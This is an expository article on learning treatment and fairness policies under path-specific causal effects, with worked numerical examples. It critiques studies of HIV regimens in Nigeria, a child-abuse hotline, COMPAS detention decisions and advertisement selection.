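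Choosing the drug with the best predicted outcome E[Y | A, H] gives the wrong rule for a path-specific policy, because the prediction averages over adherence as it was on drug A. If many patients skipped doses of a harsh drug, the prediction for that drug includes the effect of the skipped doses. Adding adherence to the predictors doesn't fix this by itself, because the doctor has to choose the drug before seeing whether the patient adheres.

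Nabi and colleagues instead define the Q-functions in an altered distribution, in which adherence follows p(M | a', H) whatever drug the patient takes and everything else behaves as in the records. Nobody has data from that distribution, but an analyst can imitate it by giving each patient the weight

w = p(M | a', H) / p(M | A, H).

A patient gets more weight if their adherence was more likely under the reference drug than under the drug they took. For the recommender, users of the new ranking get a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 if their tastes did not change and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 if they did. Their weighted mean is 0.4 × 2 × 4 + 0.6 × 1/3 × 10 = 5.2 clicks, which matches the earlier formula.

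In an invented example with two decisions, patients take either an easy drug, which is the reference, or a strong one. In each half-year, 90 percent of patients on the easy drug and 50 percent on the strong drug take their drug reliably, regardless of what happened before. On the strong drug, reliable patients therefore have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Everyone on the easy drug has a weight of 1. The outcome is a health score at the end of the year, and the history at the second decision consists only of whether the patient's blood count is good or poor.

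| Blood count at six months | Drug for the second half-year | Score if taken reliably | Score if not | Mean in the records | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Good | Easy | 10.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Poor | Strong | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Poor | Easy | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ordinary Q-learning and the weighted version both pick the easy drug for patients with a good count, with a value of 10. For patients with a poor count, ordinary Q-learning picks the easy drug, with a value of 5, and the weighted version picks the strong drug, with a value of 6.

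The analyst now moves back to the first decision. Suppose the strong drug gives a good count to 90 percent of patients who take it reliably and 30 percent of the others, while the easy drug does so for 70 and 20 percent. In the records, 60 percent of strong-drug patients and 65 percent of easy-drug patients reach a good count. The ordinary Q-learning scores are 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0 for the strong drug and 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 = 8.25 for the easy one. With weights, 84 percent of strong-drug patients reach a good count, so the scores are 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × 6 = 9.36 for the strong drug and 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 = 8.6 for the easy one. The ordinary policy therefore gives the easy drug throughout, while the path-specific policy starts with the strong drug and stays with it only if the count is poor.

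Nabi and colleagues prove that the method's estimates converge to the true values if the weighted regressions and the models of adherence are both correct at every stage. The weights are also a weak point. If only 5 percent of patients took the strong drug reliably, each of them would have a weight of 18, and the prediction would depend almost entirely on those few patients.

Another approach models the distribution of every variable and sums over all possible histories. The paper calls this parametric backward induction and labels it "G-formula" in its results. It needs no weights, but the sums grow with each decision. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* avoids some of this work by treating the choice of drug as a classification problem, in which the penalty for a wrong choice equals the outcome lost. In its simulation with two decisions, flexible classifiers helped at the second decision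 but hurt at the first, when the classifier had only baseline information.

### Value search

A clinic may want a rule simple enough to print on a card, such as "give drug 1 if the count is below some threshold". Value search starts from a class of such rules, estimates the value of each one and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It finds the best rule in the class even when some rule outside the class is better.

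The hard part is estimating E[Y(f(X), M(a'))] for a given f. The simplest estimator uses only patients who received the drug f(X). It divides each patient's outcome by the probability of getting that drug, to make up for the kinds of patients who seldom got it, and multiplies by the weight w. It requires correct models of both how doctors chose drugs and how patients adhered.

A second estimator is more forgiving. Let m(X, M) be the predicted outcome under the drug f(X) for a patient with adherence M, and let μ(X) be the average of m over adherence on the reference drug. The estimate is the average over all patients of

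μ(X) + [A = a'] / p(a' | X) · (m(X, M) − μ(X)) + [A = f(X)] / p(f(X) | X) · w · (Y − m(X, M)),

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The first term is a pure prediction. The middle term uses patients on the reference drug to correct errors in the adherence model, and the last term uses patients on the recommended drug to correct errors in the outcome model. If only the adherence model is wrong, Y − m still averages zero at every level of adherence, so the wrong weights do not bias the last term, and the middle term replaces the mistaken average μ with the average among actual reference patients. If only the outcome model is wrong, the last term removes its error. If only the model of how doctors chose drugs is wrong, both corrections average zero and the first term is already right. The estimator converges to the true value if any two of the three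 models are correct. It does not correct for a hidden common cause of adherence and outcome.

### Single-stage g-estimation

G-estimation models the difference between drugs and leaves the level of the outcome alone. For a single decision with reference action 0, the analyst writes down a formula for

γ(a, x) = E[Y(a, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | X = x],

which for a yes/no action is just DE(x), and then acts where it is positive. Nabi and colleagues use a formula that is linear in the patient's history.

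The analyst starts with patients on the reference drug, whose adherence is already at its reference level. For each of them, the analyst predicts the outcome on the other drug at the patient's actual adherence and subtracts the observed outcome. The analyst then estimates the parameters of γ by fitting these differences, with a weighted correction from patients who took the other drug.

This method only requires the analyst to describe how the benefit of one drug over another varies between patients, which may be simpler than describing how sick they are. But if the formula for γ is wrong, the rule can be wrong too. Nabi and colleagues developed a version for a single decision and left longer sequences of decisions to later work.

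### The Nigerian HIV study

Nabi and colleagues tried all these methods on the records of more than 50,000 people with HIV in Nigeria. The patients had enrolled before October 2010 in a Harvard programme under PEPFAR, the American government's HIV initiative, and none had previously taken HIV drugs. Doctors put each patient on one of five standard regimens and saw them every six months. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, so higher values are better.

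The two-decision analysis covered the first year. Patients counted as adherent if their drug supply covered at least 95 percent of days, and as having toxicity if any of three laboratory tests crossed a danger level. The path-specific policies held both adherence and toxicity at their reference levels. The one-decision analysis grouped the regimens into two sets and used the count after six months. Under the treatments patients actually received, the average was 5.64 after a year and 5.54 after six months.

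| Method | Decisions | Path-specific policy (95% interval) | Ordinary policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

The path-specific policy has the higher estimate in the first three rows and the lower one under g-estimation. Nabi and colleagues suggest that holding adherence fixed reveals the full benefit of drugs that are effective but harder to take. But the two policies' intervals overlap in every row. Because both estimates come from the same patients, overlap alone doesn't prove that the policies are equally good, and the table gives no interval for the difference.

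The two-decision figures are also hard to believe. If the logarithms are natural, as their size implies, 5.64 corresponds to a CD4 count of about 280 cells per cubic millimetre. The Q-learning figure of 7.34 corresponds to about 1,540, which is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500 that the paper gives. Reassigning patients among five standard regimens would be very unlikely to raise counts that high, even with perfect adherence. A likely cause is that the method picks the regimen with the highest prediction at each of the two decisions, and that prediction is often too high by chance. The Q-learning interval also reaches much further below the estimate than above it. Nabi and colleagues note that such intervals need a correction when the fitted policy can change abruptly, but they leave it out.

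The one-decision results are more modest. Value search tested thresholds on the starting CD4 count from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 50. The best path-specific rule gave the first group of regimens to patients below 550, and the best ordinary rule gave it to patients below 250, so the rules differ for patients in between. The paper's commentary seems to describe the ordinary rule the other way round, with the second group going to sicker patients. The two rules differ in value by 0.02, or about 2 percent in the CD4 count.

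Nabi and colleagues also reran the analysis with only adherence held at its reference level, so that toxicity could respond to the drug. The path-specific figures were then 6.78 for the G-formula, 7.00 for Q-learning, and 5.56 for both value search and g-estimation. The path-specific policy no longer has an advantage under the G-formula or value search, where the ordinary figures are 6.79 and 5.56.

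### What the path-specific figure predicts

Nabi and colleagues conclude that policies aimed at the direct effect seem to have better outcomes than policies aimed at the overall effect, but the two columns of their table give outcomes under different conditions. The ordinary figure is an estimate of the outcome if doctors followed the policy. The path-specific figure is an estimate of the outcome if doctors followed the policy and every patient's adherence and toxicity stayed as they would be under the reference treatment.

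In the invented example, the path-specific policy scores 9.36 in the world where patients take the strong drug as reliably as the easy one. If a clinic adopts the policy and does nothing about adherence, only 60 percent of patients reach a good count. The rest stay on the strong drug, take it unreliably half the time and score 4.0 on average. The average score across all patients is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is worse than the 8.25 from giving everyone the easy drug. No path-specific policy, however high its own score, can beat the ordinary optimum when adherence responds as it really does, because the ordinary optimum is by definition the best policy under those conditions. Ignoring a path also does not bound the effect along it, so nothing in the policy stops adherence from falling.

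In the example, a programme that got patients to take the strong drug as reliably as the easy one would raise the best achievable score from 8.25 to 9.36. A clinic could weigh that gain of 1.11 against the cost of the programme.

### When someone can hold the mediator fixed

Whether the path-specific value forecasts real outcomes or only describes a hypothetical depends on who controls the mediator. Adherence is a favourable case, but even there the value only loosely matches what an intervention would achieve. If nurses watched patients take every dose, adherence would be complete, which is above the reference level. The analyst would then need the outcome with adherence set to 100 percent, and could estimate it without a nested counterfactual. In the example, the best policy is the same and its score is 10.1. Reminders might instead raise the share of reliable patients to 90 percent without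 reproducing which patients would have been reliable on the easy drug. That corresponds to the interventional effect, which draws each patient's mediator value at random, and not to M(a').

Toxicity is much harder to hold fixed in practice than adherence. The same molecule damages the liver and attacks the virus, so a clinic can't give a patient one drug's potency with another drug's side effects. The clinic can treat some side effects once they appear, but that treatment is a further intervention with its own effects. The main Nigerian analysis therefore describes a situation that no clinic could create. The rerun that holds only adherence fixed is closer to what a clinic could do, but most of the apparent advantage disappears in it.

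When an action has separable parts, as with nicotine-free cigarettes, the operator can use only the part that acts along the permitted path, without having to control the mediator.

### Holding one of several mediators

Treatments usually have several mediators, and an analyst may want to hold only one at its reference level. Dolmatov and colleagues work out rules of this kind for a single decision, letting the other mediators respond to the treatment.

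Identifying the effect then requires an extra assumption. Among patients with the same X, the treatment's effect along the other paths must not depend on the value the held mediator would have had under the reference treatment. Dolmatov and colleagues show that this often amounts to the held mediator being independent of the other mediators, and they recommend the method for mediators that are only weakly related. Their motivating example, HIV treatment, looks like a poor fit because toxicity is one reason patients skip doses.

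The best policy can be estimated in two ways. The first, a form of g-estimation, requires a correct formula for the joint effect of treatment and mediators, plus either a correct model of the rest of the outcome or correct models of treatment and mediators. The second avoids such a formula by replacing the distribution of the mediators with a small set of representative points found among patients with similar records. It quickly becomes less accurate as the number of recorded characteristics and mediators grows. To measure uncertainty, both methods randomly reweight the patients many times and recompute the rule each time, because choosing the best treatment involves taking a maximum, and standard formulas for intervals are unreliable for maxima.

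A simulation with three mediators tested the path-specific rule. In each of 500 runs, a rule was learned with each of two estimators from 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 10,000 others. The two estimators' rules had average values of 10.15 and 10.13, compared with 10.17 for the best possible rule and 9.10 for random treatment, and they chose the wrong treatment for 3 and 8 percent of patients, respectively. Every model used by the estimators had the correct form, so the simulation measures the accuracy lost to limited data and gives little evidence about what happens when a model is wrong.

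Their application to kidney transplants, where the effect through rejection was negligible, maximizes survival along all paths without holding a mediator fixed. The interval for the total effect of a donor's hepatitis C included zero for 31 percent of patients, but only 3.63 percent had received a kidney from such a donor. Dolmatov and colleagues infer that more patients could have taken such kidneys without loss. However, an interval that includes zero can also include real harm, and they present the analysis as an illustration of the method rather than as clinical advice. Rules learned separately on the two halves of the data disagreed for about 13 percent of patients.

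### Finding the best advertisement by experiment

All these methods use existing data. Shrivastava and colleagues instead consider an experimenter who chooses which advertisement to show next and wants to find, in as few showings as possible, the one with the best score at the baseline advertisement's positions. The resulting policy is simpler than the HIV rules because everybody gets the same advertisement.

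The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each advertisement's score and works out which ones to show more often to distinguish the leader from its closest rivals. It stops when it can rule out, at a chosen level of confidence, every model in which a rival is better. The mediator complicates the choice of what to show. If the baseline advertisement often appears in the top slot, another advertisement's score depends on how it would do there, but showing it there almost never gives almost no information about that. The algorithm therefore makes sure that every combination of advertisement and slot gets enough showings, not just every advertisement.

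Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer stays below the chosen limit and that the number of showings approaches the theoretical minimum as the limit becomes stricter. The proofs assume an exact solution to an optimization problem at each step, but in practice the program uses a method that may not find the best solution.

The main test used about 3.16 million recorded showings from iPinYou, an advertising dataset, with ten advertisements and three levels of slot visibility. The advertisement with the most clicks overall did not have the highest score at the baseline's positions. It had appeared in the top slot 23.7 percent of the time, against 9.9 percent for the highest-scoring one, so part of its lead came from its position. Over 100 simulated runs with an error limit of 5 percent, the algorithm needed a median of 12,928 showings, compared with 21,248 for showing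 all ten equally often and 25,856 for a version that only tracked showings per advertisement. None of the three picked the wrong advertisement in any run. The middle half of the algorithm's runs needed between 4,864 and 33,984 showings. On a smaller dataset about the framing of news, the algorithm needed only slightly fewer showings than the version that tracked whole options, 5,888 against 6,400.

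The formula's score equals the nested quantity only if no hidden factor affects both slot and clicks. Randomizing the advertisement doesn't guarantee this, just as randomizing workshops didn't guarantee it in the job-search study. Unlike in the HIV clinic, however, whoever lays out the page can also assign slots at random. The experimenter can then measure clicks for each pair of advertisement and slot and average them, weighted by the baseline's slot frequencies. This gives the interventional quantity without any assumption about why some advertisements get better positions.

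## Policies under which a protected attribute has no forbidden effect

So far the constrained effect has been an effect of the decision, such as a drug's effect through adherence. In cases of discrimination, it is the effect of a variable that precedes the decision. A person has a race and a sex before an official decides anything, and either can influence both the decision and the outcome. In this section, S is the protected attribute, A is still the decision, and forbidden paths start at S.

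Nabi and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, use the example of a child abuse and neglect hotline that gets thousands of calls a year. Screeners decide for each call whether to send a caseworker. They know some background facts X, the family's race S, and mediators M that race may influence, such as whether relatives receive public assistance, have been in prison or have a record of drug use. Later, child protective services may separate the child from the family, and the child may be hospitalized. The utility Y combines these two outcomes.

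Race can affect the decision directly, if screeners treat otherwise identical calls differently, or through the mediators. Nabi and colleagues consider the direct path clearly impermissible. The path through a mediator may be acceptable if the mediator predicts abuse. Race can also affect separation through the hotline's decision or directly, for example because caseworkers or courts treat families differently. Nabi and colleagues suggest forbidding both paths.

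The mathematics doesn't determine which paths to forbid. For example, prior reports to the hotline may predict abuse, but if neighbours report some families more readily because of their race, the path through prior reports is suspect. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017), the source of the method, gives the example of a fitness test, which an employer may reasonably use when hiring construction workers but not accountants. It also quotes an American appeals court, which asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. This is a nested counterfactual, with race changed and the mediators left as they were.

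Race can also be correlated with an outcome that it doesn't affect, because some background factor is related to both. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) calls this a spurious path and analyses it alongside the direct and indirect ones. The constraints below apply only to effects, not to spurious correlations.

### Measuring the forbidden effect

Suppose the only mediator is whether the family has a prior report, half of the callers are Black and half are white, and there are no background facts. The numbers are invented.

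| Families | Share with a prior report | Chance of a visit, no prior report | Chance of a visit, prior report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Black | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Screeners visit 32 percent of white families and 50 percent of Black families. If Black families had prior reports as often as white families do, screeners would visit 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of them. The direct effect of race on the decision is therefore 10 percentage points, and the other 8 come through prior reports. With s for Black and s' for white, the general formula for the forbidden effect on the decision is

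Σ (E[A | s, M, X] − E[A | s', M, X]) · p(M | s', X) · p(X), where the sum is over all values of X and M.

The formula for the forbidden effect on the decision takes the gap in visit rates between families of different races with the same record and averages it over the records of white families. Replacing A with Y gives the forbidden effect on the outcome, which combines the direct path from race to outcome with the path through the decision. Both formulas rely on the assumptions listed earlier for nested counterfactuals, with race as the action.

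### The nearest fair world

Records of past calls reflect past discrimination, including earlier decisions that officials based on poor data. Nabi and colleagues call this retrospective bias. A new policy can also add unfairness, which they call prospective bias, for example by setting a lower threshold for visiting Black families. Nabi and colleagues aim to remove both by learning the policy from an altered distribution.

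Let p be the distribution that produced the records. The fair world p\* is the distribution closest to p in which every forbidden effect is zero or lies within stated bounds. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) · log(p(z)/q(z)), summed over all possible cases z.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q gives low probability to cases that are common under p. If p splits cases evenly between two groups, a q that splits them 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that splits them 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.51. The q with the smallest divergence also gives the observed cases the highest average log-probability. The analyst therefore fits models by maximum likelihood, as usual, but accepts only parameters that satisfy the constraints.

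The analyst could change any part of the distribution to meet the constraints: the background facts, the attribute, the mediators, the decisions or the outcomes. Nabi and colleagues change only the models of the attribute, p(S | X), and of the mediators, p(M | S, X). They leave the decisions free because the new policy will replace them, and the outcomes free because the policymaker doesn't control how families respond. They estimate the forbidden effect on the decision with the average over all cases of

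( [S = s] / p(s | X) · p(M | s', X) / p(M | s, X) − [S = s'] / p(s' | X) ) · A,

where the square brackets are 1 or 0, as in value search. The estimator for the outcome has Y in place of A. The ratio of mediator probabilities does the same job as the weight w in the HIV study, and in the example it gives Black families a weighted visit rate of 0.42, as before. Neither estimator needs a model of decisions or outcomes, so the analyst can bring both estimates within bounds by adjusting only the models of S and M.

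### Learning a policy for cases from the unfair world

Once the policy is in use, calls still come from real families, whose race and records follow p, not p\*. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a guarantee for the fair world does not carry over to cases drawn from the real one. The policy therefore can't use a family's actual race or mediators.

One solution is to estimate the outcome of each action for each combination of race and mediators, then average these estimates using the fair world's frequencies for families with the same X. The policy picks the action with the best average, so it depends only on X and, in later decisions, on what happened after earlier decisions. The other solution is to replace each recorded race and mediator with a random draw from the fair-world models and learn from the altered records. Either solution can be combined with Q-learning, value search or g-estimation.

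Nabi and colleagues' Q-learning formula also weights each combination by the probability that past screeners chose the action being scored. For a single decision, the score for a visit is then an average over the kinds of families screeners tended to visit, not over all families with the same X. If screeners mostly visited families in serious trouble, visits would look worse than they are. The supplement's version for g-estimation omits this weight, which is correct for comparing actions.

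Averaging discards a lot of information. A hotline that follows this method can't use a family's prior reports, even if everyone agrees that the path through them is acceptable. Nabi and colleagues note that changing more of the models gives a fair world closer to the real one, but the policy must ignore more variables.

In prediction, one can change the outcome model and leave the other variables as they are. Nabi and Shpitser did this with records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They treated the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3, and they required this figure to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The constraint lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent,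 while leaving race out lowered it to 64.0 percent.

### Synthetic cases and the COMPAS records

Nabi and colleagues first tested their policies on synthetic data with 5,000 cases and two successive decisions. The forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.92 before they restricted it to between −0.1 and 0.1. They also restricted the effects on the two decisions, measured as odds ratios, to between 0.95 and 1.05. The supplement adds a version with one decision.

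| Decisions | Method | Value of the ordinary policy | Value of the fair policy | Value of past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Q-learning | 7.22 | 6.10 | 4.82 |
| 2 | Value search | 7.62 | 6.27 | 4.82 |
| 1 | Q-learning | 1.41 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 1 | Value search | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 1 | G-estimation | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.24 |

The fair policies keep a little over half of the ordinary policies' improvement on past decisions when there are two decisions, and at least four fifths when there is one. Value search considers only a limited class of rules, so its higher figures for two decisions must come from estimation error or a wrong model in one of the methods. Nabi and colleagues don't specify whether they average the fair policies' values over cases from the real distribution or from the fair world. Only an average over real cases would measure how much value a decision-maker gives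 up for fairness.

Nabi and colleagues' second experiment uses 5,278 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS records, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from Broward County, Florida. The records contain age, sex, race, prior convictions, the risk score from 1 to 10, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Nabi and colleagues assume that the 28.9 percent of defendants with a score of 7 or more were detained before trial. They forbid the direct effect of race and permit its effect through prior convictions.

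The records contain no measure of utility, so the analysis uses an invented one. Releasing someone who does not reoffend has utility 1, detaining anyone has utility −1, and releasing someone who reoffends has utility −θ. If the probability of reoffending is r, release has expected utility (1 − r) − θr, so detention is better when r is above 2/(1 + θ). This threshold is about 67 percent at θ = 2 and 50 percent at θ = 3. At θ = 1 or below, detention is never better.

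For most values of θ, the fair policy has a smaller racial gap in detention rates than the unconstrained policy, but does not eliminate it. Between θ = 2 and θ = 3, the two policies differ, and both detain fewer people than the assumed past decisions. Above 3, both detain more. The policies' utilities are nearly equal over a range of θ, even around 2.6, where their detention rates differ, but the utilities differ more near 3. The choice of θ thus affects both how many people are detained and how much utility the fairness constraint appears to sacrifice. Nabi and colleagues stress that their utility function is only illustrative.

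They suggest that also constraining the path through prior convictions would close more of the gap. But a rule that uses neither a defendant's actual race nor their actual convictions can treat the groups differently only through age and sex. If the experiment followed the paper's method, the remaining gap must come from differences between the groups in those two variables.

### What the guarantee covers

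The abstract of the paper by Nabi and colleagues includes a guarantee that the chosen policy will produce a joint distribution for new cases that satisfies the fairness constraints. This guarantee rests on their Theorem 2, by which, if the analyst's models of the attribute and the mediators make the forbidden effects zero, the effects are also zero in the distribution that combines these models with any mechanism for decisions and outcomes. Nabi and colleagues conclude that the result holds for any choice of policy.

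The hotline example contradicts this. In the table above, the gap in visit rates is 10 points both for families with a prior report and for families without one. The formula for the forbidden effect averages this gap over the records of white families, so it gives 10 points whatever share of them has a prior report. The model of race doesn't appear in the formula. More generally, if race shifts the decision or the outcome by the same nonzero constant c at every level of M and X, the forbidden effect is c in every world that differs from the real one only in its models of S and M, so no choice of those models can make it zero.

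The estimate can still be zero. Suppose the analyst keeps the mediator model but assumes that 56.8 percent of callers are Black instead of 50 percent. The weighted average over the records becomes 0.5 × 0.42/0.568 − 0.5 × 0.32/0.432, which is about zero. But screeners are still 10 points more likely to visit a Black family. The estimate changed only because the weights no longer match the records. If the same weights were applied to cases drawn from the altered world, where 56.8 percent of callers are Black, the estimate would again be 10 points.

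The proof in the supplement fails here. Its last step sets a weighted average over cases from the fair world to zero "by choice of" the constrained models, but the analyst chose those models to make the average over the observed records zero. The step is valid only if the analyst imposes the constraint on the formula itself, which the example shows can be impossible.

*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2022) reports a simulation in which this seems to have happened. The data come from known equations in which the attribute changes the outcome by 2 − 2X + M + XM, where X has mean zero and the mediator M is 0 or 1. The first two terms average 2, and M + XM is negative only when X is below −1, so no model of the mediator can reduce the average effect below about 1.92. Yet the paper reports a constrained effect of 0.05 for the estimator that uses only the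 models of the attribute and the mediator. That figure must be the estimate from mismatched weights rather than the effect in the constrained world.

The constraint can sometimes be met. Suppose screeners were 10 points more likely to visit Black families than white families when neither had a prior report, but 10 points less likely when both had one. The forbidden effect would then be zero in a fair world where half of white families, instead of 30 percent, had a prior report. The theorem holds for that world as long as screeners act as they did in the records. But the effect would be zero only because the fair world changes how many white families have a prior report, while screeners treat the two groups exactly as before.

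The theorem also fails when the policy changes, because the proof uses the decision and outcome averages from the records. A policy of visiting every Black family and no white family has a forbidden effect of 100 points, whatever the models of race and mediators. A less extreme new policy also changes the average outcome for each combination of race and mediators, so models chosen to cancel the old gaps generally don't cancel the new ones.

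The policies that Nabi and colleagues recommend do better than this. When there is a single decision, they don't use actual race or mediators, so race has no effect on the decision along any path, in the real world as well as the fair one. This result doesn't need the theorem. If only the direct path to the decision is forbidden, leaving out race alone is enough. For example, if a policy visits every family with a prior report, race has no direct effect on which families are visited, though the policy visits 50 percent of Black families and 30 percent of white ones.

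When a policy makes several decisions, leaving race and the original mediators out of its inputs may not be enough. The second decision can use what happened after the first, such as whether services separated the child. If race directly affected that event, race also affects the second decision through it, a path that Nabi and colleagues' general scheme forbids.

Preventing forbidden effects on the outcome is harder, because the policy does not change families' race or records, or how people respond to them. If courts separate Black children from their families more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a race-blind hotline does not stop them. The hotline removes the path from race to the outcome through its own decision, but the direct path remains.

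### Moving the constraint into the outcome model

Nabi and colleagues' 2022 method puts the constraint on the outcome model instead. With one mediator, the method writes the average outcome as

E[Y | X, S, M] = h(X, S, M) − h̄(S) + w₀ + w·S.

Here S is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other. The function h describes how the average outcome for each value of S varies with X and M, and it equals zero when both are zero. The term h̄(S) is the average of h over the population's X and the mediator values that people have under the reference value of S. Averaging the whole expression in the same way cancels the first two terms and leaves w₀ + w·S, so w is the direct effect.

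Any outcome average can be written in this form, so the rewriting does not restrict the model. The analyst can remove the direct effect by setting w to zero and fitting the rest with standard software, which avoids complicated constraints on many parameters at once. A constant shift, which no mediator model could remove, is the coefficient w. The same rewriting works for other sets of forbidden paths if the attribute has two values and the set includes the direct arrow. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* later derived closed-form solutions for constrained predictions.

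The 2022 paper also describes a method that gives each observed case its own weight, instead of counting all cases equally, so that the background facts X can differ between the fair world and the real one. The method models the historical and new cases together and treats the new cases' outcomes as missing data, so the predictions no longer need to average over race and mediators.

The simulation above compares these methods on 5,000 cases, a fifth of them without outcomes. The unconstrained model has a mean squared error of 1.00 and a direct effect of 2.19. The original fair-world method has an error of 3.50, and setting w to zero reduces it only to 3.38, because the predictions still average over variables. Reweighting the background facts gives an error of 1.17, or 1.57 when combined with the rewriting.

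The last two figures show near-perfect accuracy, which is too good for predictions that are fair to the actual population. A rough calculation from the generating equations gives an error of at least 1.9 for any predictions with no average direct effect among the actual people. The reweighting probably explains the discrepancy. The direct effect includes the term 2 − 2X, which is zero at X = 1 and negative above it, so a population with more high-X people can have an average effect of zero while the predictions hardly change. Much of the direct effect would remain among the actual people.

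The rewriting is valid for predictions because the analyst controls them. An employer can use a score in which race has no direct effect, whatever the real relationship between race and job success, but can't set w to zero in the real outcomes. A policy learned from the rewritten outcome model would be the best one if the direct effect didn't exist, but it would be applied to people whose outcomes still depend on that effect.

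### What the available actions can change

Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, make a similar objection to the 2019 method. They describe it as planning in a "projection" of the real process, from which the analyst has removed the unfair information. They ask instead how much the available actions can reduce a disparity. They divide the average outcome into three parts: f(s, x), which no action changes, h(a, x), which depends on the action but not on the attribute, and g(a, s, x), which depends on both. Their constraint limits the difference in g between groups and does not restrict f.

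In one example, a company chooses recruiting campaigns to attract as many applicants as possible. The company can't change which industries appeal to members of different groups, but it can avoid campaigns that work much better for one group than another. The split into three parts is not unique, since the analyst can move any function of s and x from f to g without changing the total. The limit therefore depends on a convention, for instance that f is the average outcome under a reference action.

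Gultchin and colleagues also propose a constraint for cases where the existing disparity is legitimate or the decision-maker only wants to avoid making it worse. It requires the gain over the current policy to have the same distribution in every group. Because nobody can observe the same person under both policies, the constraint can only limit bounds on that distribution.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, work out when a policy can be fair in both its decisions and its outcomes. Their strictest condition requires that, among people with the same recorded information x, the groups have the same chance of each action and the same average outcome. With two groups and two actions, they prove that such a policy exists only if, for every x, a group that does better than the other under one action does no better under the second. If x includes the mediators,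 this is a condition on the direct effect of the attribute at each level of the mediators.

Suppose that, among families with the same recorded information, Black children score on average 3 points lower than white children on some measure of welfare after a visit, and 1 point higher without one. A hotline that visits each family with probability 0.25 makes the groups' average scores equal, since 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. It is the only race-blind policy that does so, whether visits help or harm children. As long as the groups' average outcomes differ under at least one action, the requirements of race-blindness and equal average outcomes determine the policy, regardless of utility.

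If Black children score 1 point lower with or without a visit, no race-blind policy makes the outcomes equal, but a policy that treats the groups differently might. If a visit raises every child's score by 3 points, the hotline could visit all Black families and a random two thirds of white families. Black children would then gain 3 points and white children 2 on average, which closes the gap. This policy removes the effect of race on the outcome by creating a direct effect of race on the decision, which Nabi and colleagues' constraints also forbid.

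When no policy meets both requirements, Bian and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of each, using the mean squared difference between the groups' chances of treatment and between their average outcomes. Among the policies for which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse, they choose the one with the highest value. One application is a government training programme for entrepreneurs, where one demographic group was nearly 20 percent less likely than another to secure an internship. They point out that a programme like this could admit everyone on equal terms and still leave such a gap, because some participants lack transport or have relatives to care for.

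## What a path constraint costs

In a calculation with invented numbers, ignoring the path through tastes lost the recommender's operator one click per user, and banning any effect through tastes in every group eliminated the whole gain. When the task is to predict an outcome rather than choose an action, a formula gives the exact loss in performance.

### The price of a fair prediction

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* derives this formula for predictions scored by squared error. Let z stand for everything on record about a case, including the protected attribute S. Without a constraint, the best prediction ψ₀(z) is the average outcome among cases with record z. Let Θ be the forbidden effect of S on these predictions. The best predictions with no forbidden effect are

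ψ\*(z) = ψ₀(z) − Θ · D(z) / σ²(D).

D(z) is the weight of record z's prediction in the forbidden effect, which equals E[D(Z) · ψ(Z)] for any predictions ψ. If the whole effect of S is forbidden and the rest of the record is a background fact X, the weight is 1/P(S=1 | x) for a person with S=1 and −1/P(S=0 | x) for a person with S=0. People whose S is rare for their X therefore have the largest weights in absolute value. The weights average zero, so their variance, σ²(D), is the average of D(Z)².

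The formula comes from putting a weight λ on the effect, as the λ rule does for policies. The mean squared error of any predictions ψ equals that of ψ₀ plus the mean squared change, E[(ψ(Z) − ψ₀(Z))²], so the analyst wants the smallest such change that removes the forbidden effect Θ. Minimizing (ψ − ψ₀)² + λDψ for each record separately gives ψ = ψ₀ − λD/2. This lowers the effect by λσ²(D)/2, so the effect reaches zero at λ = 2Θ/σ²(D). Substituting this λ gives the formula above and a mean squared change of Θ²/σ²(D).

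The cost grows with the square of the effect removed. If the constraint tolerates an effect of t, the cost is (Θ − t)²/σ²(D), so tolerating a fifth of the original effect cuts the cost by 36 percent and tolerating half cuts it by 75 percent. The cost also falls as the weights become more uneven, because the analyst can then change a few heavily weighted predictions a lot and barely change the others.

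### Who bears the correction

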